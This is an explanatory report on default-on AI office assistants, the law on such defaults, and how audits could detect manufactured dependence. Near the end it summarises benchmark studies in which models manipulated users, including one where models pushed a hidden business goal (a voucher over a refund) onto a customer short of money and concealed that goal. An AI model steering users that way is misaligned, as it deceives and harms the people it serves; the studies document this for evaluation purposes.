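| The vendor states its purpose and the price | People can't judge a default without knowing who gains from it and who pays | More text, which many people will skip |
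| Unrequested action needs prior consent | The officer can delete a draft but can't unsend a letter | More questions, and less time saved |
| Users can set help to preserve their skills | People may not notice a slow loss of skill | Slower work, and one more setting to understand |

Wording can make refusing harder than accepting, even when both take the same number of clicks. After a new rule from the US Federal Reserve, banks encouraged customers to opt in to expensive overdraft cover with messages such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Sunstein gives this as an example of manipulation because the wording made declining an optional service feel like a loss. An office program that asked "Are you sure you want to lose your assistant?" would use the same trick, even if the buttons for accepting and refusing were the same size.

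The vendor can reduce the drawbacks of lasting refusals by announcing a major new version once and leaving it turned off. It shouldn't make users refuse again after every update. Users can also consent without being asked before every action. The officer could agree once that the assistant may file routine letters, but still require it to ask before it changes a repair date.

Preserving skills is the norm with the weakest evidence, because nobody has shown how much ability office workers lose when software drafts for them by default. That is a reason to make hints optional, so that trainees can choose them while experienced officers go straight to a draft.

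AI developers already profess some of these norms. Microsoft researchers' 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction recommend making AI services easy to call up and dismiss, giving users global controls over what the system does, and telling them when it changes. Word's checkbox for Copilot fits the advice about global controls poorly. Microsoft's privacy setting fits it better but breaks the norm about existing functions. The guidelines don't mention price.

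In its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. This standard is close to the idea of manufactured dependence, and it has the same difficulty as Mary's health plan, since a year of use can change what a person endorses. In its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI instructs its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

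Both documents mainly govern what a model does once it is running. They don't determine whether an office program starts it unasked, how large its button is, or whether a user's refusal last month still applies. When Claude runs inside Copilot, Microsoft and the customer's administrator decide those things. A model could therefore follow its developer's principles in everything it writes and still reach the officer through a default that breaks most of the norms in the table.

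### When the employer consents

Consent can make manipulation acceptable. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Consent can also be implied if there is good reason to believe the person would agree. When that belief might be wrong, Sunstein thinks it may make sense to ask.

At work, someone other than the user usually consents to the assistant. The council's administrator accepts it, and the officer finds it on her screen. The council has the authority to choose her software, require a standard letter and tell her to use AI for routine replies. An open instruction like this isn't manipulation, though she may still have good reasons to object, because she knows who wants what from her and can argue with it.

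That authority doesn't allow the council to agree, on the officer's behalf, to an influence she can't see. Sunstein asks whether a democratic vote could authorise a government to manipulate its citizens, and answers that "the fact that a majority wants to manipulate them is no defense". An employer's signature is a weaker basis than a vote, since the officer had no say in it. If the drafts shift her view of tenants' complaints without her noticing, the council can't waive her objection.

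The council can't endorse a loss of skill on her behalf either. It could reasonably decide that faster letters from its housing department are worth having officers who write less well unaided. But the officer takes her skills to her next job, so the council's judgement can't replace hers.

An employee's agreement to use an AI assistant may mean little if refusing looks bad. She might leave it on because her manager is keen and her employer counts users. An employer that wants to know whether staff want the assistant should let them turn it off without explaining why, and should keep individual usage figures from their managers. Where the job requires AI, the employer should say so and give staff paid time to practise working without it.

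Sometimes even the employer hasn't decided to use the assistant. When Microsoft turns Claude on for organisations whose administrators never changed the setting, it treats an administrator's inattention as the consent of the whole staff. The administrator and the officer may both be happy with the result, but neither has agreed to it. Whether the law requires more than this is a separate question.

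## What does the law require of AI defaults?

The law mostly requires companies to tell consumers honestly what an AI feature costs and how they can avoid paying for it. No general rule in the EU, the UK, the US or Australia makes vendors leave an assistant off until someone asks for it. Employees have less protection than consumers, because the vendor's contract is with their employer.

### The plan behind the cancel button

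Regulators in Australia, Italy and the UK are examining how Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans and raised their prices, while the "Classic" plans kept the old features at the old price. In Australia, the change began on 31 October 2024 and raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

In October 2025, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over two emails and a blog post. The ACCC alleges that these messages misled roughly 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal into thinking they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could find a third option, the Classic plan, only by going to their account, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid this plan to keep more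 people on the more expensive one.

In November 2025, Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds to those who moved to Classic. The company said, "In hindsight, we could have been clearer" (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). According to the law firm Maddocks (2025), subscribers had until 31 December to switch, and the ACCC stressed that the offer was not a settlement. The ACCC still wants penalties and compensation for consumers.

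The penalties could be much larger than the refunds. The maximum for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit to the company, whichever is greater. If the benefit cannot be determined, 30% of the company's turnover during the breach replaces three times the benefit. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid an extra A$50 for one year, Microsoft would have gained A$135 million, and three times that is A$405 million. The actual gain from one year must be smaller, because Family subscribers paid only A$40 more and some people cancelled or switched.

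Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (July 2026) describes. The company accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic, but argues that new features are "the essence of a subscription software model". It calls Classic a retention offer, a deal for customers about to leave, and says the plan would get no further AI updates and would eventually end. It also points out that its emails explained how to manage a subscription, and that a later blog post and support article, from January 2025, did mention Classic.

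The retention argument has some merit, since companies often save their best offers for departing customers. But Classic gave subscribers what they already had at the price they already paid, rather than a discount on the new plan, so someone reading an email about their renewal would reasonably expect it to mention Classic. The law firm Maddocks also thinks Microsoft will struggle, because a message about a customer's choices can mislead by leaving out a cheaper one, even if the company mentions it elsewhere. The court had not ruled when Maddocks gave this opinion.

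### Italy and the UK

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM, 2026) opened its investigation on 26 June under consumer law, which it also enforces. It suspects that Microsoft gave subscribers information in fragments and didn't make clear enough that their plans now included Copilot and Designer, another AI service. Microsoft also seems to have put subscribers on the more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. The authority says Microsoft's communication of the change may also have been an aggressive practice, one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice.

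Italy's case comes closest to challenging a default itself, because an accusation of aggression, unlike one of misleading people, can concern how hard it was for them to act on what they knew.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case on 27 July into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal misled customers, and whether customers got key information about the plans and the difference in cost before they decided (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA is gathering evidence, has made no finding, and plans its next update by the end of the year. It cites Part 8 of the Enterprise Act 2002, an older procedure that requires it to ask a court to order a company to stop the conduct. Under newer powers, which generally cover conduct from April 2025, the CMA can decide consumer cases and impose fines itself.

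### Why these cases are not about reliance

None of the three authorities alleges that Copilot made anyone dependent. If Microsoft had described the Classic plan in its first email, the ACCC would have had little basis for complaint, even if subscribers had kept Copilot and become worse at writing without it. A subscriber who never opened Copilot could still have lost A$50. A higher price is also easier to prove than a lost skill, because it appears on the bill.

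The cases are relevant to one part of manufactured dependence, namely what people would have accepted in a free and informed choice. The ACCC believes many subscribers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. The number who switched after Microsoft's apology email would help test this, though some people will have ignored that email too.

None of these cases helps the housing officer, because the ACCC explicitly excludes business subscriptions and the Italian and British cases also concern the personal and family plans.

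### From buying a service to using it

The Italian case applies national rules that implement the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive bans misleading statements and omissions, aggressive practices, and other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour. One sign of an aggressive practice is a disproportionate barrier to ending a contract or switching to another product. Whether an "off" switch four menus down counts is uncertain, because the directive protects "transactional decisions", most obviously buying, paying and cancelling. Leaving automatic drafting on for another day is less clearly a decision of this kind. The European Commission interprets the term broadly in its guidance, to include continuing to use a service, but the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

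Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a company that uses a preselected option to add an extra charge to a new contract has to refund that charge. This would cover a pre-ticked box that added an AI assistant to an order, but probably not a price rise for an existing subscriber.

Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company may change a digital service during a contract, beyond what is needed to keep it as promised, only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. The company also has to inform the consumer clearly and can't charge extra for the change. Consumers can leave without paying a penalty if the change makes the service noticeably worse for them, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. This right to leave is close to the norm that people should be able to refuse AI without losing existing functions. A vendor would argue that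 a new AI button doesn't make a word processor worse, and that a higher price on renewal belongs to a new contract period.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The Commission may issue guidance on practices such as giving one choice more prominence, asking people again after they have already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. These practices closely resemble those described in complaints about Copilot. The article protects business users as well as consumers, but it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store material and spread it to the public at a user's request. A word processor used to write a private letter isn't one. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers.

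### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close much of this gap for consumers. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Its ban on deceptive and manipulative design uses wording similar to Article 25's but would cover any trader with an online interface. A blacklist would ban some designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU.

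The proposal's change to the definition of a transactional decision might matter more for AI assistants than the blacklist does. It makes explicit that continuing to use a service is such a decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could then challenge a design that keeps people using a free assistant, without having to show that it made them buy anything.

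Regulators and courts would also have to decide which designs "manipulate" people, so the philosophers' disagreement about hidden influence and pressure would affect real cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, a vendor whose assistant openly keeps reappearing has a defence, though the proposal also covers designs that distort consumers' behaviour in other ways.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal, including its attention to AI agents that act for people, but objects that it leaves too much to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a group that has campaigned for stronger rules. The objection also applies to AI defaults, because a better "off" switch doesn't help people who never look for it.

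The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on it. If adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. It would protect only consumers, so it would not cover the software the officer uses at work.

### The AI Act's threshold of harm

The EU's AI Act has fewer gaps in whom it protects. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone, including employees. The vendor doesn't have to intend the result, because the ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. But several conditions must all hold:

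- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to the person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Most AI defaults would not meet these tests. A floating button may steer people towards an AI system, but it is ordinary interface design and arguably not a technique that the system itself uses. A slanted draft is more likely to meet them. If a vendor deliberately made its drafts play down tenants' complaints, and the officer therefore refused an urgent repair to a ceiling that later fell in, the harm to the tenant could count.

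A slow loss of writing skill would be much harder to fit in. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, mentions harm that builds up over time, but only in connection with exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A lawyer would also have to identify the decision that caused the harm, and the officer, who just kept accepting drafts, may never have made one.

Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so the high threshold keeps a severe penalty from applying to design choices such as prominent buttons. It also means that the Act's best-known protection against manipulation covers almost no everyday office assistance.

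### Data protection by default

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept, is the only major law here that requires a particular default. Article 25 requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose.

This rule concerns data, but it can also affect what help the assistant gives by default. If the council's purpose is to help officers who ask for a draft, it has little reason to let the assistant read the letters of officers who don't ask, and automatic drafting becomes hard to justify. But if the council describes its purpose as preparing a first draft of every letter, the assistant needs to read them all. The council can therefore weaken the rule by describing its purpose more broadly, although it still needs a lawful reason for that purpose.

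For the officer's letters, the council is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, while Microsoft processes it on the council's behalf. Most of the duty to choose a suitable default therefore falls on the council, which didn't design the software. The council can't easily resolve this by asking for the officer's consent, because European regulators doubt that employees are usually free to refuse their employer.

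The GDPR also helps explain how Microsoft can treat an administrator's silence as permission to turn on Claude. A company that processes data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to bring in another processor, but the customer can give general authorisation when it signs the contract. The company then only has to announce each new processor and give the customer a chance to object. A council with such a contract has already agreed to an opt-out system, perhaps years before it knew about Claude.

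### American law and Britain's subscription rules

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it meets all of these conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
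- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A vendor that puts a plain "off" switch beside its drafts has a strong argument on the second condition. The argument is weaker if the vendor turns the assistant back on after every update, because people have already tried to avoid it. In either case, the FTC would still have to show substantial injury. Small financial losses to many people can qualify, but annoyance usually doesn't. Nobody has measured how much skill people lose because of a default.

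American law is stricter about defaults that charge money. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, an online seller that treats silence as agreement to keep paying must disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC had also written a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, but an appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

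The UK plans to introduce new subscription rules in spring 2027. Companies will have to give people clear information before they sign up, remind them before certain renewals, make it easy to cancel, and allow cooling-off periods in which they can change their minds. These rules should help people who have forgotten they are paying for an assistant, but only if they are consumers. The rules cover payment and cancellation, so a company could comply and still turn on automatic drafting for every subscriber.

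### The inquiry into Microsoft's business software

In a separate case, the CMA began investigating on 14 May 2026 whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software (*Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, this status is for very large companies with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The inquiry covers programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams when businesses and public bodies use them, and the Copilot features that work with them, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. The CMA asked at the outset whether bundling and default settings make it harder for customers to switch.

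On 16 October, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft this status. It published responses to the proposal on 2 December and must make its final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). It plans to look further into whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms (Woollacott, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026).

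Microsoft opposes the designation, arguing that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them, and that commercial success doesn't prove entrenched power. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the proposal has support from Google, which sells a rival office suite. The central concern is the price and terms of running Microsoft's software on other companies' cloud services. AI features are one of several subjects for possible later work.

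Designation alone wouldn't require Microsoft to change anything, but the 2024 Act would then let the CMA require it to present default settings so that users can make informed decisions in their own best interests. The CMA could also require Microsoft to give explanations and reasonable notice before making changes that are likely to affect users materially. These powers cover business users as well as consumers. If the CMA used them for Copilot, a British council could get a clear choice about automatic drafting before the feature was switched on.

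A remedy for bundling would probably help the officer less. In 2025, Microsoft settled an EU competition case by promising to sell versions of its office suites without Teams at a lower price. A similar remedy for Copilot would let the council save money or buy another company's assistant. But competition law would not prohibit grey paragraphs from a rival's assistant, and the officer might still be unable to turn them off.

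### What remains for employees

The table compares the norms for default assistants with the legal protection that people have now.

| Norm | Consumers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is as easy as accepting | Partly protected, mainly when they pay or cancel | No general rule for office software |
| A refusal lasts | Little protection outside online platforms | Little protection outside online platforms |
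| Existing functions stay usable | Some protection in the EU if a change makes the service noticeably worse | Depends on the employer's contract |
| The vendor states its purpose and the price | Strong protection on price, little on the vendor's commercial purpose | A right to know why the employer uses their personal data, but not what the vendor gains |
| Unrequested action needs prior consent | Mostly limited to payments and some uses of data | The employer can usually authorise it |
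| Users can set help to preserve their skills | No rule | No rule |

Employment law fills few of these gaps. An employer can generally decide which software its staff must use. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers about "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or promote, but an assistant that drafts letters normally isn't classed as high-risk.

German employees have more say than most because their elected works councils share decisions about technology that can monitor staff, which may include an assistant that logs who uses it. But this right has limits. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The right would help the officer if her managers tracked how often she used the assistant, but it would help less if her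 only complaint was that she was forgetting how to write letters.

An employer can get by contract much of what the law does not require. Before it renews its office suite, the council could ask Microsoft for settings that updates will not change, separate controls for AI and older features, and a promise that new AI features will be off by default. A single council may have too little bargaining power to get all this, but several buying together might succeed. The council could also give its staff some of these protections without Microsoft's agreement, for example by leaving automatic drafting off and telling them how to turn it on.

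## How could an audit detect manufactured dependence?

An auditor would have to inspect the software and also run an experiment on its users. Inspection can show that a vendor has made its assistant hard to refuse, but not that anyone has come to depend on it. An experiment can show how much turning the assistant on by default increases its use, and whether that use leaves people worse at working without it. It is harder to establish whether they would have accepted the assistant if their choice had been informed and free, and even a good experiment can only narrow down the answer.

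### Counting the steps to refuse

Governments already have a method for inspecting tedious processes, called a sludge audit. Sludge is unjustified friction that makes it harder for people to achieve their goals. *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, from the New South Wales Behavioural Insights Unit in Australia, describes a two-part audit in which auditors work out how long each step takes and what that time costs, then rate the step on scales that draw on behavioural science. In one trial, a department that gives away trees used the method to cut the time customers spent on the process by 73%.

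The OECD's *Fixing frictions* reports that 16 governments have tried such audits, and lists four psychological costs to look for. The housing officer might face all four when she tries to stop automatic drafting. She has to find the right menu (a search cost), choose between options whose effects are unclear (a decision cost), and work out what "experiences that analyse content" means (a cognitive cost). She may also feel she has no control over her own screen (an emotional cost).

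To audit an assistant, someone would start with a new account and record every click and second it takes to accept the assistant, then do the same for refusing it. Comparing the two as a ratio doesn't work, because accepting a default takes no clicks at all. The total effort of refusing is more useful:

yearly effort of refusing = *s* × *n* × (1 + *r*)

Here *s* is the time one refusal takes, *n* is the number of places the user has to refuse the assistant, and *r* is the number of times it comes back during the year. Suppose a refusal takes 30 seconds, the officer uses four programs on two computers, and two updates undo her choices. She then spends 12 minutes a year refusing. If the vendor moved the switch to a menu that saved her ten seconds each time, she would still spend eight minutes. A single switch that covered every program on both computers and survived updates would take her 30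 seconds.

An audit should apply the same test to the settings administrators use to turn AI features off. Kaspersky, a security company, lists six policies for blocking the Copilot sidebar and related AI features in Microsoft's Edge browser. An administrator sets five of them to "false" but has to set the sixth to 1, although 0 would be the obvious value for "off".

Some friction is justified. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit points out that nobody should be able to delete all their files with one click. Deciding which steps are excessive takes judgement, and Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, criticises existing sludge audits as vague and hard to put into practice. *Seeing Sludge*, which describes a scorecard for organisations, also notes that one person's sludge may not bother another. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts separately from any verdict on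 them, and time ordinary office workers as well as experts.

### Comparing regions, accounts and updates

The closest published model for such an audit is *Over the Edge 2.0* (Brignull and Bowles, 2026), which examined how Windows steers people towards the Edge browser. Brignull and Bowles set up eight virtual machines (simulated computers) to cover two versions of Windows in the US, India, the UK and Germany. They made each machine appear to connect from the right country and stored dated screenshots of every step in a public database. Then they compared what they saw with the list of deceptive patterns they had used in an audit two years earlier.

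The same version of the Copilot app had two settings for using a person's Edge data switched on in the US and India, but off in the UK and Germany. Other problems appeared in every region. Copilot opened links in its own side panel even after the auditors had chosen another browser as their default. When they restored a Windows 10 backup on a new Windows 11 machine, their chosen browser was missing and Edge had become the default.

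Mozilla, which competes with Microsoft, paid for the audit. The public screenshots partly offset this conflict of interest, because anyone can check whether a button was where the auditors said it was. Readers may still disagree with the auditors' verdicts on particular designs.

Brignull and Bowles did not examine Copilot inside office programs. An audit that did would also have to compare account types, such as personal and business accounts, with and without a paid Copilot licence. For business accounts, it should include some organisations whose administrators have never changed the setting and others whose administrators have refused.

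An auditor needs two identical computers to test whether a user's choice to turn off an AI assistant survives an update. The auditor turns Copilot off in Word on one computer, leaves the other unchanged, and takes screenshots of both after every update. If a button returns to its old place on the first computer, the update has reversed the user's choice. If a button appears somewhere new on both, the vendor has added a feature that the old setting doesn't cover. This comparison could have explained why Copilot buttons reappeared in June 2026.

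Vendors often show different designs to different users, and they can change a program remotely from day to day. A single computer may show a design that most people never see, so the auditor needs several accounts of each type and repeated visits. For example, checking four programs with three account types in four regions every month takes 576 walkthroughs a year.

AI agents could do much of the clicking in an audit. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built one to go through the steps for requesting personal data from 456 data brokers, companies that trade in such data. They compared its results with manual checks of 100 of the sites. The agent recognised several kinds of obstruction well, but anti-bot tests stopped it on some sites. It was also poor at judging which parts of a page stood out visually, which matters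 here because prominence is a large part of what people dislike about AI buttons.

Auditors can constrain their own judgement by following the procedure Sun and colleagues used. Annotators first asked whether a design broke a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity. If it did, they then identified how it got in the user's way. An auditor who follows this order can't call a design deceptive merely because it has many steps.

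### Randomising the default

An interface audit can establish what the vendor did, but measuring how the default affected people would require an employer or vendor to vary it at random. The search-engine experiment is a good model because it randomised defaults and later prompted some people to choose again.

Everyone in the experiment would have the same assistant and could turn automatic drafting on or off at any time. One group would start with it on and another with it off. A third group would have to choose, after reading a plain account of what the assistant does and what researchers know about its effects on skill.

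Before the experiment, every participant would write a letter without AI as a baseline. For the next few months, the software would log their use of the assistant. It should count a use only when a participant sends a letter containing some of the assistant's text, not when a draft merely appears on the screen.

At the end, everyone would choose whether to have the assistant from then on, with no option preselected and their answers hidden from managers. They would then write another letter without AI and look for mistakes in a flawed one, since they need to stay able to check the assistant's work. Scorers wouldn't know which group each writer had been in. The auditor would also record who postponed or refused the test, as a sign of reluctance to work without AI.

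Text shared between colleagues complicates the design. If the officer copies a paragraph from a teammate whose AI drafts are turned on, her own setting no longer determines whether she uses AI text. Assigning everyone on a team to the same group would reduce this problem, but the experiment would then need more people because members of a team tend to work alike.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Each group has 1,000 people.

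| Group | Use the assistant weekly | Average score without it (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Default on | 60% | 67 |
| Default off | 15% | 70 |
| Active choice | 35% | 69 |

The auditor would calculate three measures.

- **Extra use caused by the default.** This is 60% − 15% = 45 percentage points, or 450 people in every 1,000.
- **Unwanted use.** Of the 600 weekly users who had kept the default on, 150 choose "off" when asked, which is 25%. The auditor should separately report the choices of people who left the assistant on but ignored it.
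- **Loss in unaided performance.** The default-on group scores 70 − 67 = 3 points lower on average.

Three points may seem small, but that average includes many people whose behaviour the default didn't change. If the default affects skill only by drawing more people into weekly use, the whole loss falls on the extra 450:

loss per person drawn into use = 3 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 6.7 points

That assumption could easily be wrong. People who never keep a draft still read some of the grey text, which may affect them too, as in the autocomplete experiments. Suppose each of the 400 non-users in the default-on group loses one point from reading drafts. That accounts for 0.4 of the three points, and the loss per person drawn into use falls to 2.6 ÷ 0.45, or about 5.8. The default may also lead people who would have used the assistant anyway to use it for more of their letters. A few people may find the drafts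 so irritating that they turn the assistant off for good, although they would have asked it for help now and then if it had been off by default.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the three-point loss runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points. The loss per person drawn into use could then be between 3.7 and 9.6 points. With only 100 people in each group, the interval for the average loss would run from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the auditor couldn't tell whether there had been any loss. Adjusting for first-test scores would help, but most councils would still need to join with others to get a clear answer.

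The active-choice group can show whether the default draws in people who are especially likely to lose skill. Compared with the default-off group, its usage is 20 percentage points higher and its average score is one point lower, a loss of five points per extra user. Moving from active choice to default-on raises usage by another 25 percentage points and lowers the average score by another two points, or eight per extra user. In this invented case, people who use the assistant only because it was already on lose more skill than those who choose it, though real results might show the opposite.

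### When use has changed the user

A serious objection to relying on the final choice is that an officer who has become worse at writing letters may keep the assistant because she now needs it. A default that caused more dependence might therefore seem to have more satisfied users.

The active-choice group helps because its members choose before the assistant could have weakened any of their abilities. In the example, 350 of them use the assistant. The groups differ only in the setting, so about 350 of the 600 default-on users would presumably have used it after an active choice too. The other 250 or so use it only because it was already on.

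At the end, 150 of the 600 choose "off". If all 150 are among the 250 who would not have taken up the assistant at the start, then 100 of those 250 now want to keep it. If none of them are, all 250 want to keep it. The objection therefore applies to between 100 and 250 of the 450 people who keep the assistant.

Those people may have discovered that the drafts are good, as some people did with Bing, or they may have lost the ability to do without them. The auditor could test the first explanation by letting the default-off group try the drafts for a week before they choose. A week is probably too short for them to lose much skill. If they then choose the assistant about as often as the default-on group does, learning what it is like is enough to explain the preference.

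To test whether people keep the assistant because of lost skill or habit, the auditor could give a random half of the default-on group two weeks of paid practice without it before the final choice. If fewer of them keep it than in the other half, many of the original choices depended on lost skill or habit. This is the better of the two tests, but it costs more, and an employer might not want to pay for it.

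Even then, the audit could not identify which individuals had a manufactured dependence, because nobody can observe how the same officer would have turned out under each setting. The experiment can only estimate how common the problem is in a group, but that is enough to judge a default.

### What chatbot benchmarks measure

A cheaper option is to test the AI model itself, as several benchmarks do. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Other AI models judged the replies and found such behaviour in 48% of cases on average. The most common kind, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it, which would be a serious fault in an office assistant. The rarest, at 13%, was flattering users by distorting the truth. Because the prompts were meant to provoke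 the behaviour, these rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it, and the models tested are now old.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models support people's capacity to shape their own future. It used 500 tests for each of six behaviours, and an AI judge took points off each reply for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
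|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for important information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
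| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The result on learning is the most relevant to dependence. The simulated users asked for help without being told the answer, but the typical model explained everything and then gave the answer. Models varied widely. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 62.0% and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values, and a single overall score would have hidden that weakness.

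These tests involve only one message and one reply. The newer *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 benchmarks into 809 measures and tests ten recent models in conversations of up to six turns, in which simulated users press them to behave badly. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work for them, only 16.3% of the time.

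Newer models still tend to do people's work for them when they should be teaching, though an experienced officer may want the work done. The benchmarks can't show whether anyone lost a skill, because the users are simulated.

They also don't cover the settings that surround a model in a product. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the private instructions companies give their chatbots, and that nagging might appear in apps that send notifications. Sturgeon and colleagues found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked clarifying questions, but did so less after almost any addition to the prompt, such as a word limit, which an office program may well add.

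In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a hidden instruction can change a model's advice. They asked 15 models for advice on everyday decisions, then gave each one a business goal that conflicted with its original advice. In one case, a customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund until the researchers told it to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

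Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. In the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% without the instruction to 54.1% with it. A benchmark that tested the models only without the instruction would have missed most of this behavior.

An assistant's wording is only part of its deployment. Two office programs running the same model with the same instructions would get identical scores on all these benchmarks, even if one drafted every letter unasked and the other waited for a click.

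### Who could run an audit, and with what data

Almost anyone can inspect the interface of a program they can buy. 404 Media's *Opting Out of Gmail's Gemini AI Summaries Is a Mess* describes a journalist's attempt to remove Google's assistant from the news site's own accounts, which amounts to an informal friction test. The OECD says teams don't need expertise in behavioural science to run a sludge audit, though they benefit from a mentor. Business accounts are harder to inspect because the auditor needs administrator access, so a council's IT department is better placed to audit them than a consumer group.

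Only someone who controls the setting can run the experiment. A vendor could do it most easily, since it already tries out designs on different groups of users. A large employer could also do it by giving groups of staff different settings, preferably with outside researchers scoring the tests and withholding individual results from managers.

The vendor also holds the best records of use. It can log when a draft appears, how much of it the user keeps, and when someone switches the assistant off. It may also have results from its own design tests. Brignull and Bowles think Microsoft has probably tracked how particular designs affect browser use, because large technology firms normally do. A regulator with the power to demand documents should ask for those results first, since they may already show whether the design leads to extra use.

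Employers see less than vendors do. Google gives administrators a report on Gemini use, according to Kaspersky, but it doesn't measure the quality of the text. Employers do have the finished letters, and they can test how well people work without AI. Vendors normally have no measure of unaided work, so even full access to their logs wouldn't provide one.

Researchers can rely less on vendors by collecting data themselves. Allcott and colleagues used a browser extension and needed Bing's internal records only for a separate question about how search results improve with more data. An extension for a word processor would be more intrusive, because it could capture letters about tenants' health or debts. It should record how much of the assistant's text remains in a letter without storing the letter.

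Outsiders who see only conversations can detect some problems but not others. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise when a reply exploited a customer's vulnerability, and it was right 79% of the time. But it could not reliably detect whether a hidden instruction had caused the behaviour when that instruction also directed the model to conceal its goal. Conversation logs may reveal even less about lost skills. The labelling rules in *Who's in Charge?* exclude people who use AI extensively for technical tasks without emotional dependence, so a programmer who could no longer code alone might not count as dependent.

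### How the results could be gamed

A vendor could pass an interface audit by reducing clicks while making the wording more confusing. It could also fix the design only in regions where regulators are looking, as Brignull and Bowles suspect Microsoft of doing with browsers. Auditors could make both harder by timing people who have never seen the menus and running unannounced tests in several regions.

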